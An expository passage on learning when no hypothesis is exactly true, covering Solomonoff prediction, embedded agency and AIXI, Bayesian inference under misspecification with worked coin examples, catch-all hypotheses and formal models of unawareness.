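The class of all functions is useless for prediction, but perhaps a smaller class could still contain every plausible world. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every process that a computer program could generate. In the standard version of the problem, the learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next digit.

Requiring unanimity does not help here, because whatever the sequence has been so far, one program prints it followed by a 0 and another prints it followed by a 1. Solomonoff's method is instead Bayesian: it gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called its prior, predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses, and raises the weight of those that predict well. Because programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., every one of them can have a prior above zero. The prior then has a grain of truth whenever the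 real process is computable, and a standard theorem implies that the predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities. But such a learner never outputs ⊥, and the theorem does not specify when its predictions have converged.

It also cannot run on any computer. Sterkenburg shows this with a simple version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963:

1. Suppose that some program p can take any sequence so far and compute the probability of each possible next bit.
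2. Build a new sequence one bit at a time. At each step, run p and append a bit to which p gives a probability of at most one half.
3. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable. Yet p never gives the next bit more than an even chance, so it never learns the sequence.

Every predictor that could run thus fails to learn some computable world. The program that generates this world doesn't need to be much longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to contradict its predictions.

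Solomonoff and, more rigorously, Leonid Levin tried to escape this result by enlarging the class to include hypotheses that are only semicomputable. A program can approximate the probabilities of such a hypothesis with estimates that rise toward the true values, but nobody can tell how far below those values the estimates still are. The probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can also sum to less than 1, because a program may stop printing. The weighted average of all the hypotheses in this larger class is itself in the class, so Putnam's argument no longer excludes it.

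But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that these ratios are not even semicomputable. If they were, one could construct a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, although it is supposed to learn every computable sequence. One would append 1s until the rising estimates showed that the predictor gave another 1 a probability above one half, then append a 0 instead, and repeat.

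That leaves only a series of estimates that eventually converge but may rise or fall along the way. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop at one of them. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument defeats it again. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also concludes that no computable approximation matches the ideal's long-run behavior.

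Theorists still use universal classes to study what an agent could do with unlimited computation, and one design for a pessimistic agent relies on such a class. But even an agent with unlimited computation would be assuming that nature is computable, and Sterkenburg points out that it is hard to know whether this is true.

### Why a bounded agent cannot contain the real world

MIRI's 2016 talk gives a more practical reason to doubt realizability: hypotheses must be small enough for the learner to represent. It also notes that KWIK works only for very simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables.

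*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, develops the argument for agents that are part of the world they model. An agent larger than its environment could store an exact model of it, along with every alternative the agent considers possible. An agent inside the environment would have to include every detail of itself in the model, and that part alone would be as big as the whole agent. More memory doesn't solve this, because the extra memory is also part of the world the model must describe.

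*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally. One of its example environments is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. These rules can carry out any computation, so a patch of cells could in principle be an agent. The paper proves that a patch of any finite size can't produce every pattern of input and output, because it has only finitely many internal states. It doesn't show that the agent will ever need a pattern it can't produce, so how much this limitation matters in practice remains open.

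Self-reference creates a different problem, which remains however large the hypothesis class is. *Embedded Agency* describes someone drawing a map of a road that is still being built, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build something else. No map, however large, can be accurate, because the road depends on the map. Putnam's sequence has the same structure, since each new bit depends on what the predictor expected.

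The problem affects even AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI chooses actions to maximize its expected reward over all semicomputable environments. AIXI is not itself semicomputable, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside the first AIXI's hypothesis class. The existing theorems about how well AIXI acts all assume realizability, so they don't apply to such a world.

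*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that also tries to predict its own actions, which come from a process outside its hypothesis class. In the test case, the environment repeats each action back to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will copy its last action. But an adversary would have to choose those actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. They also found that rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment of this kind.

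Randomization offers a way around self-reference, at least in theory. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both know a definite prediction of what they will do, one of them has a reason to falsify it. A prediction of even odds gives neither player such a reason. Reflective oracles generalize this idea. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

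*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this device to construct a class that contains every computable strategy for playing a game. The class also contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which of its strategies their opponents are using. Each player can therefore give the others' real behavior a probability above zero, which earlier work had achieved only for small classes. So an agent's presence in its own world doesn't by itself make realizability impossible. But agents of this kind need unbounded computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation. A real agent has to fit its hypotheses into a limited memory.

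### Does the learner have to be able to compute its hypotheses?

A small agent might still hold a true description of a large world. The rules of the Game of Life take only a few lines, but their consequences can be as complicated as any computation. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges that an agent could similarly know the correct laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

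*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces an alternative to Bayesian learning developed by AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. The essay states that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that is computationally more complex than the agent itself. In a related objection, a reader replied that learning is hard because of the complexity of the class as a whole, not that of any single hypothesis in it.

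The reader's example is a class of two functions, each of which assigns a number to a network of points and links. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. No known method computes either function quickly for every large network. Yet a learner that can choose which networks to have labeled needs only one label to identify the true function. It can choose a network of n points, with n greater than 1, in which every point is linked to every other. The label will be n if the first function is the true one and 1 if the second is.

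Kosoy accepted the point but called it mostly immaterial. She argued that, outside contrived examples, a feasibly learnable class rarely contains hypotheses that the learner can't feasibly evaluate. She found it extremely implausible that a class could contain an exact description of the real universe and still be feasible to learn and possible to specify in practice. People use learning algorithms because they don't know enough to write the answer down, so the class they supply has to be very broad and mostly uninformative.

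The reader's example shows that a learner can identify a rule it can't compute. But KWIK requires correct answers, and knowing which of the two functions is true doesn't tell the learner what that function outputs on a large, tangled network. The enumeration algorithm also starts by computing every hypothesis's output on the current input, so it can't check whether the hypotheses agree if it can't compute some of those outputs. So for a learner that must know its answers, the example does little to weaken Kosoy's conclusion.

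Kosoy's claim about the universe is a judgment of plausibility, not a theorem, though it fits with the drawbacks of a larger hypothesis class and the limits on memory. It also concerns exact descriptions of the whole universe, and a learner with a narrow task, like the bar owner's, needs much less.

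## What does a Bayesian learner do when every hypothesis is false?

If no hypothesis that an agent can store is exactly true, the agent needs a way to learn from false ones. Bayesian learning looks more promising than unanimity because it weights its hypotheses and doesn't have to delete one after a single wrong guess. Statisticians have proved where the weights end up, including in some cases where every hypothesis is false. But the guarantees in those cases are much weaker than the ones that assume realizability, and the learner can become almost certain while its predictions get worse.

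Let w(h) be the prior weight of hypothesis h, with all the weights adding up to 1. After the learner sees data x, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

w(h | x) = w(h) × h(x) / Σ w(h′) × h′(x)

Here h(x) is the probability that h assigned to the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis in the class. The division makes the new weights add up to 1, so even if every hypothesis predicted the data badly, the least bad one can still end up with nearly all the weight. A hypothesis outside the class starts with no weight and never gains any.

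### What the merging theorem promises

The classic result for the realizable case is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let P be the true probabilities and Q the learner's, which are the weighted average of its hypotheses. The theorem requires P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. This holds if the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment some positive weight w. Q(A) is then at least w × P(A) for every event A, so Q(A) can be zero only if P(A) is zero.

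*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the theorem that, under that condition, the largest difference between Q(A) and P(A) given the data so far, over all events A, almost surely shrinks to zero. These events can concern the whole infinite future, so the learner's probability that all ravens are black approaches the probability that someone who knew P would give. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the same theorem to answer whether two people with different priors who watch the same data will come to agree.

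The theorem covers only what the learner goes on to observe. In the navigation problem, an agent that always takes the middle route can predict everything it sees there and still be wrong about the top route.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging. Suppose a learner spreads its prior evenly over every possible bias of a coin whose true bias is 0.3. No single bias then has positive prior probability. The long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.3 with probability 1, but the learner always gives that event probability zero, so its probabilities never merge with the true ones. Its prediction for the next flip still converges to 0.3. A learner can therefore predict well one step ahead without absolute continuity, if its class contains the true hypothesis or hypotheses arbitrarily close to it.

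### Two coins, both wrong

Now suppose the class contains only two hypotheses, which put the coin's probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.6. They start with equal weights. The true probability is 0.45, so both are false.

Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. After 45 heads in 100 flips, the odds are 3⁴⁵/2⁵⁵, or about 82,000 to 1. The table shows a run in which 45% of the flips are heads throughout. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

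| Flips | Odds for 0.6 | Disagreement | Predicted chance of heads | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 10 to 1 | 0.117 | 0.562 | 0.112 |
| 40 | 92 to 1 | 0.041 | 0.596 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 82,000 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.150 |

Disagreement nearly vanishes while the error triples. Before the first flip, the learner would have correctly bet on tails at even odds. After 100 flips, it bets on heads with great confidence and loses an average of ten cents per dollar bet.

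The best way to use these two hypotheses would be to keep a weight of 0.625 on 0.6 and 0.375 on 0.2, which averages to exactly 0.45. Bayes' rule doesn't keep those weights, because it assumes that one of the two coins produced the entire run. It also compares the coins only with each other. Checking the data against the winning hypothesis would show that 45 heads is suspiciously few for a coin that should give about 60, but the updating rule doesn't include that check.

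### The closest hypothesis wins

The coin with probability 0.6 won because it is closer to the truth by a particular measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p\* and a hypothesis h, it is

D(p\* ‖ h) = Σ p\*(x) × ln(p\*(x)/h(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero if h matches p\* and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if h rules out something that can happen. For the two coins:

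- D(0.45 ‖ 0.6) = 0.45 ln(0.45/0.6) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.4) ≈ 0.046
- D(0.45 ‖ 0.2) = 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.8) ≈ 0.159

On average, each flip raises the natural logarithm of the odds by this difference, 0.113. After 100 flips the logarithm is about 11.3, which gives the odds of 82,000 to 1. In general, the odds against a hypothesis grow exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to its extra divergence.

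The hypothesis that is closest in this sense may not be the closest for the learner's purposes. If the true chance of heads were 0.39, the posterior would favor 0.6, even though 0.2 is numerically nearer. The posterior switches from favoring 0.2 to favoring 0.6 when the true chance is about 0.387, not at the midpoint of 0.4.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses that depends on the class, the prior and the true source of the data. This set contains only the true hypothesis when the class includes it, but may contain several hypotheses otherwise. Berk gives an example in which the way the posterior divides its weight among them never converges. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior converges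 to a single point, again without assuming that the class contains the truth.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to very large classes and proved how fast the posterior concentrates. Apart from some technical requirements, their result needs four things:

1. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
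2. Some hypothesis in the class has the smallest divergence from that distribution, and the divergence is finite.
3. The prior gives positive weight to every neighborhood of that hypothesis.
4. The class is not too complex. Roughly, a limited number of statistical tests must be able to separate the closest hypothesis from all those that lie some distance away.

The posterior then puts almost all its weight arbitrarily near the closest hypothesis, which can still be useful. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can find the right one even if it falsely assumes that the errors are normally distributed. The closest hypothesis then has the wrong error distribution but the right curve, which is what the learner wanted to know. But neither the theorem nor the posterior shows how far the closest hypothesis is from the truth.

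The learner's confidence looks even stranger when two hypotheses are equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a learner that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads for a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so a run with 55 heads and 45 tails leaves odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one. More than a third of runs of 100 fair flips are at least this uneven, in either direction. If the flips continue, the lead switches repeatedly between heads and tails, and the learner swings between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

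### A sequence with no closest coin

The concentration theorem requires a fixed source of data, and an agent in a changing world may not have one. By Laplace's rule of succession, a learner that spreads its prior evenly over all biases of a coin gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) on the next flip after h heads in N flips.

Suppose first that the flips alternate strictly between heads and tails. The rule's prediction converges to one half, which misses the obvious pattern. But no hypothesis in the class does better, because the flips are independent under every one of them.

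Now suppose the outcomes come in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After the block of 4 heads, the learner has seen 5 heads in 7 flips, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, or two thirds. The next 8 flips are all tails. By the end of that block, it has seen 10 tails in 15 flips and gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65%, but the next 16 flips are all heads. At the end of every long block, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that will not occur in the next block. It continues to favor that outcome for roughly the first third of the next block, and because the blocks double, each run of wrong predictions lasts about twice as long as the one before. A learner that expected each flip to repeat the last one would be wrong only once per block.

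No single coin bias fits this sequence best in the long run, because the share of heads never settles. The posterior still narrows, because its spread depends only on the counts of heads and tails and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of flips. After 20 blocks, or about a million flips, the standard deviation is below 0.0005. The learner is then almost certain that the coin lands heads one time in three, even though the last half a million flips were all tails and the next million or more will all be heads.

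### What disagreement measures

Many practical methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among predictions. An engineer may train an ensemble, which is a set of models fitted to the same data from different random starting points, or draw several hypotheses from a posterior. If their predictions for an input are far apart, the system reports high epistemic uncertainty.

A theorem supports this practice when the class contains the truth. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) group the most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until the group holds a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%. They prove that if the truth has positive prior weight, all the hypotheses in this group almost surely come to agree with the truth about the future. Any hypothesis that keeps disagreeing with the truth loses its weight and drops out. So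 once the learner has got things right, its leading hypotheses should agree closely.

Without realizability, agreement and accuracy come apart, and a short identity shows how. Let the hypotheses give predictions θ for some quantity whose true value is θ\*, and let m be their weighted average. Then

average of (θ − θ\*)² = average of (θ − m)² + (m − θ\*)².

The first term on the right is the disagreement, which a learner can compute because its formula doesn't contain θ\*. The second term is the squared error of the learner's prediction, which the learner can't compute from the posterior. For the two coins, disagreement in this squared form falls from 0.04 to about 0.000002 over 100 flips, while the second term rises from 0.0025 to 0.0225.

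Adding members from the same class to the ensemble improves the estimate of the first term but gives no information about the second. A thousand coin models that all assume independent flips will agree closely about the doubling blocks. An engineer can use disagreement among the models to see which hypotheses the data have not yet distinguished, which helps in deciding what to observe next. That disagreement can't reveal a possibility that none of the models represents. Some theorists therefore give the learner a set of priors instead of one. Experiments are needed to determine how badly the problem affects ensembles of neural networks, since a network's class is far richer than a pair of coins.

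Under misspecification, the posterior's spread may be a poor guide even to uncertainty inside the class. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows this for credible intervals, which are ranges that hold a stated share of the posterior. Suppose a learner estimates an average and assumes that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 5. The closest hypothesis has exactly the right average, and the posterior concentrates around it. But the 95% interval is only a fifth as wide as it should be, so it contains the true average only about 30% of the time, however much data the learner collects. If the real standard deviation were well below 1, the interval would be needlessly wide. The paper concludes that the coverage of credible intervals under misspecification can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

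### When the learner misses even the best hypothesis

In the cases so far, whenever one hypothesis was closest to a fixed source, the posterior concentrated on it. This can fail when the class is infinite. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs a problem in which a Bayesian learner never settles on the best classifier in its class, even though that classifier has a large prior weight.

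Every input is a list of yes-or-no features, and each classifier uses one of those features as its predicted label. In Grünwald and Langford's construction, one good classifier is wrong on, say, 20% of inputs, and infinitely many bad ones are each wrong on 30%. All the bad classifiers are correct on the 40% of inputs that are easy, and each is right or wrong as if by a fair coin toss on the remaining 60%, the hard ones.

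To apply Bayes' rule, the learner needs probabilities, so it assumes that each classifier has a fixed error rate that is the same for every input. Here is roughly what happens after 1,000 examples:

1. About 600 of the examples are hard. Any given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰.
2. There are infinitely many bad classifiers, so some have perfect records by luck. The first of these is likely to turn up somewhere around number 2⁶⁰⁰ on the list.
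3. The prior falls off slowly, giving the k-th classifier a weight not much below 1/k. The lucky classifier therefore starts with a weight of roughly 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, and its perfect record costs it almost nothing more.
4. The good classifier starts with a large weight but has made about 200 errors. Even with its error rate set at the ideal 20%, it gives the observed labels a probability of only about 2⁻⁷²².
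5. The lucky classifier ends up far ahead. On new inputs it is wrong 30% of the time, like all the other bad ones.

More data doesn't help, because both exponents grow in proportion to the number of examples. Each lucky classifier eventually makes errors and its posterior probability drops, but by then another one further down the list has a perfect record. Grünwald and Langford prove that if the best classifier errs 20% of the time, a learner that picks the single most probable classifier can stay at an error rate of up to about 36%. For a learner that averages over the whole posterior, they prove that the error rate can stay as high as nearly 26%, though they suspect the true figure is also about 36%.

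The class is misspecified because it assumes one fixed error rate. In reality, the other features show which inputs are easy and reveal the label on those inputs. Grünwald and Langford can construct such a failure for any positive divergence, however small, from the truth to the closest hypothesis. The prior weight of that hypothesis can be arbitrarily close to 1. The problem is still learnable, since a simple non-Bayesian method that minimizes a bound on future errors converges to the best classifier.

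This doesn't contradict the concentration theorems, which require the class to be either fairly simple or convex (containing every weighted mixture of its members), and Grünwald and Langford's class is neither. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) also gives examples in which enough prior weight near the closest hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the posterior concentrates there.

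An infinite list of lucky classifiers may seem like a curiosity, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression, where a learner predicts a number from a weighted sum of variables. In their main experiment, the learner could use up to 50 variables, but only four mattered. It assumed that the noise was equally strong everywhere. In fact, each data point had a 50% chance of being noisy, and otherwise all its variables and its outcome were exactly zero. The zero points lay exactly on the true line, so one might expect them to be harmless. The hypothesis class contained the right line and the right average amount of noise.

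The standard Bayesian learner nonetheless favored models with far too many variables. Over the first 100 observations, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, and it was overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. It recovered only with much more data, and even more slowly when it could use 100 variables. When the noise really was equal everywhere, the same learner did very well.

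Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to averaging. A mixture of many bad hypotheses can give the observed data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, just as mixing a coin that has a 0.2 chance of heads with one that has a 0.6 chance can produce a 0.45 chance, which neither coin has. Bayes' rule gives more weight to whatever makes the data more probable, so the learner keeps the mixture even though the hypotheses in it predict the outcome poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen" and say more study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data.

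### Tempering the posterior

Their remedy is to make the learner trust its data less. A tempered posterior raises the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

w(h | x) ∝ w(h) × h(x)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner keeps its prior. The best value depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen use an algorithm called SafeBayes to choose it. SafeBayes tries a range of values and, for each, runs through the data in order. At each step it scores how well, on average, a single hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior predicts the next observation. It keeps the value with the best total. A mixture can predict well even when all its members are poor, and scoring single hypotheses removes that advantage. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian methods, which score the mixture, did not work.

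In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was false. When the assumption was true, it was competitive in the main experiment and better in some others. With the noise-free points included, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy, as one would expect when half the points carry little information.

Tempering helps the learner find the best hypothesis in its class, but it isn't designed to do more than that. With η = 0.5, it only halves the speed at which the learner becomes confident. In the two-coin example, the odds after 100 flips are about 286 to 1 instead of 82,000 to 1, but the learner still predicts heads with a probability of almost 0.6. After another 100 flips at the same rate, it is as certain as the standard learner was after the first 100.

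A low value from SafeBayes can serve as a rough warning that something is wrong with the model. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the value falls well below 1 only if the standard posterior fails to concentrate. The two coins would probably not produce a low value, because in that example the posterior concentrates quickly on a false hypothesis.

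## Can a learner leave room for possibilities it has not thought of?

A Bayesian learner can never come to believe a hypothesis that is missing from its list. An obvious remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list and give it some probability from the start.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science call this entry the catch-all hypothesis, a name that comes from Abner Shimony. According to Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Shimony argued that experience has taught us that science is difficult, so each explicit hypothesis should get a fairly low prior and the catch-all a fairly high one.

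The catch-all also answers an objection that the statistician G. A. Barnard put to Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962 and again as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to 1 only over all the possible hypotheses, and Barnard thought that nobody can list them all. The catch-all is the hypothesis that none of the named ones is true, so adding it completes the list by definition.

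The trouble starts with the first data, because Bayes' rule needs each hypothesis's likelihood, the probability that it gave to the data. The hypothesis "this coin lands heads 60% of the time" gives a definite probability to any run of flips, but "this coin is not one of those on my list" doesn't. Take the two coins with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6 again, and give each a prior of 0.45 and the catch-all the remaining 0.1. After 45 heads in 100 flips, the catch-all's posterior depends on what we decide that it predicted:

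| What the catch-all stands for | Its posterior probability |
|---|---|
| A coin that lands heads 90% of the time | almost 0 |
| A coin with an unknown bias, all biases equally likely | 73% |
| A coin that lands heads 45% of the time | 96% |
| A process that was certain to produce this exact sequence | almost 100% |

The catch-all covers every hypothesis that nobody takes seriously or has yet thought of, including the great discoveries of the future. Salmon calls its likelihood, the probability of today's evidence if the catch-all is true, utterly intractable, because estimating it would be "an attempt to guess the future history of science".

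A learner that considers only the most plausible alternatives can misjudge the catch-all's likelihood, even if it approximates the catch-all's prior well. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines the principle behind this shortcut, that a good approximation of the prior also gives a good approximation of the likelihood. Suppose that the alternatives we can think of hold 99% of the catch-all's prior and give the evidence a probability of 0.001, while a far-fetched one holds the other 1% and gives the evidence a probability of 1. Leaving out the far-fetched one barely changes the prior, but it makes the likelihood about eleven times too small.

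Salmon's own solution is to compare only the named hypotheses. The ratio of two posteriors is

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)],

and the catch-all doesn't appear in it. The odds between the two coins are still 82,000 to 1, whatever the catch-all stands for. But the learner no longer has a probability for either coin, so it can't make a definite prediction. Before the first flip, the chance of heads could be anything from 0.36 to 0.46, depending on what the catch-all predicts. After 100 flips it could be almost anything between 0 and 1, since the catch-all might by then hold nearly all the probability. Once it may stand for any process at all, the learner is no better off than one that allows every function.

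Salmon thinks the ratio is enough for science, where the practical question is which available theory to prefer. But the ratio leaves out theories nobody has thought of, as one of his historical cases shows. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster pointed to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that has passed through certain gases. A gas could block light of one precise color and let through light of a very slightly different color. Neither the wave theory of light nor the particle theory could explain this. A scientist could still have ranked the two theories, but the explanation depended on the physics of atoms, which nobody had yet conceived. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point".

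The catch-all is more useful after somebody has thought of the new hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of doctors who have a list of diseases that might cause a patient's symptoms, plus a catch-all for any other cause. When a new disease is discovered, they take it out of the catch-all and make it a separate hypothesis with likelihoods they can calculate, leaving a smaller catch-all. The philosopher John Earman described this in 1992 as shaving theories off the catch-all, but he was not satisfied with it. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 0.1, the second 0.05 and the tenth about 0.0002. A theory's prior would then depend on when somebody thought of it, not on how plausible it is.

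### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford's work gives a reason to assign the catch-all a high probability, at least in fundamental science. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, much as the enumeration algorithm does, and this works only if the true theory is among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argued from historical cases that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. Today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too.

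One reply, from Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger in 2015, is that if capable people have looked hard for a rival theory and found none, it is more probable that few rivals exist. The catch-all's probability should then fall as the search goes on. How far it should fall depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was a rival to find, and in Stanford's cases capable people had also looked and found nothing. Even if Stanford is right, his argument only helps to set the catch-all's prior. A record of past surprises doesn't show what the next new theory will predict, so the catch-all's likelihood is as indefinite as before.

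### The unawareness theorem

Economists met a similar problem in the theory of contracts. Someone who orders a new house may not foresee that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway, so the contract doesn't cover that case. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual models of knowledge can't describe someone who is unaware of a possibility.

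These models start with a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event E is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". Being unaware of something here means not thinking of it at all. A doctor who had never heard of AIDS was unaware of it. As soon as somebody asked her what it was, she would have become aware of it and known that she didn't understand it.

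The usual models only appear to allow this. In a Sherlock Holmes example from Dekel and colleagues, a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at canine ones. Watson understands either noise, but when the night is silent he doesn't realize that nobody came, and he still considers all three possibilities open. He then doesn't know that there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he thinks the dog may have barked, in which case he would know. This resembles unawareness. But Dekel and colleagues define unawareness as a lack of knowledge at every such level, and under that definition, in the model Watson is aware that he is unaware of the human intruder. He may well suspect that he has overlooked something, but he can't be aware of exactly what it is.

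To rule this out, they require three things of any concept of unawareness:

- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that she is unaware of a specific event, so KU(E) = ∅.
- AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

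The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of the event U(E).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, she never knows U(E), so "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state. As an event, it is the whole of Ω.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, she doesn't know Ω.

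Knowing Ω only means knowing that the true state is one of the states in the model. Most models assume that agents always know this, a property called necessitation, so nobody in them is ever unaware of anything. Most models also assume monotonicity, which means that an agent who knows an event knows everything it implies. Every event implies Ω, so under monotonicity alone, an agent who is unaware of anything knows nothing.

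Dropping both assumptions allows some odd models, so Dekel and colleagues add the weaker requirement that an agent who is aware of a statement knows the obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. With this requirement and the three axioms, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

The theorem is about knowledge, not learning, but a Bayesian learner makes an assumption similar to the one that causes the problem. It assigns its hypothesis class a total probability of 1, so it is certain that the class contains the truth. The coin learner had to give up that certainty to give a catch-all hypothesis some probability.

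*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the theorem's usual reading, arguing that Dekel and colleagues did not establish their claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces can represent two of them but may be inadequate for the third.

### Richer models and growing awareness

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states to describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. They suggest adding subjective states, in which a statement that the agent has never considered is neither true nor false. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a model of this general kind for several people. It uses many state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others, and a person who lacks a concept reasons in a space whose vocabulary doesn't include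 it. The model allows real unawareness and satisfies all the requirements in the literature at the time.

An economist can use such a model to predict what people will leave out of a contract. The model is less useful to the people themselves, because whoever writes down the richer space has already thought of the missing possibility.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe how a person's probabilities change when they become aware of a new possibility. Every old possibility loses the same fraction of its probability to the new one. Someone who gave rain 60% and sun 40%, and then realizes that it might snow, could give snow 10% and lower the others to 54% and 36%. The ratio of rain to sun is still 3 to 2. Bayes' rule preserves ratios in the same way when possibilities are removed rather than added. Karni and Vierø derive their rule from assumptions about consistent choice,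 but it doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It also applies only after the discovery, so on its own it gives no reason to look for new possibilities.

### Searching for actions nobody has thought of

An agent can look for new possibilities without being able to describe them, if it knows it may be missing some. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) added this to the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Their agent starts out aware of only some of the actions, but it has an extra action, "explore", which may reveal a new one. For a mathematician, exploring could mean looking for a new way to prove a theorem.

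The answer depends on the discovery probability D(j, t), which is the chance that the t-th exploration succeeds when j actions remain to be found and all earlier explorations have failed. Suppose that exactly one action is missing. The table shows the chance that it is still missing after a given number of explorations, for two discovery probabilities that both fall as t increases.

| Explorations | D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) | D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)² |
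|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| no limit | 0% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows an example from the paper. There, the agent has at most a 50% chance of ever finding the missing action, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action would bring.

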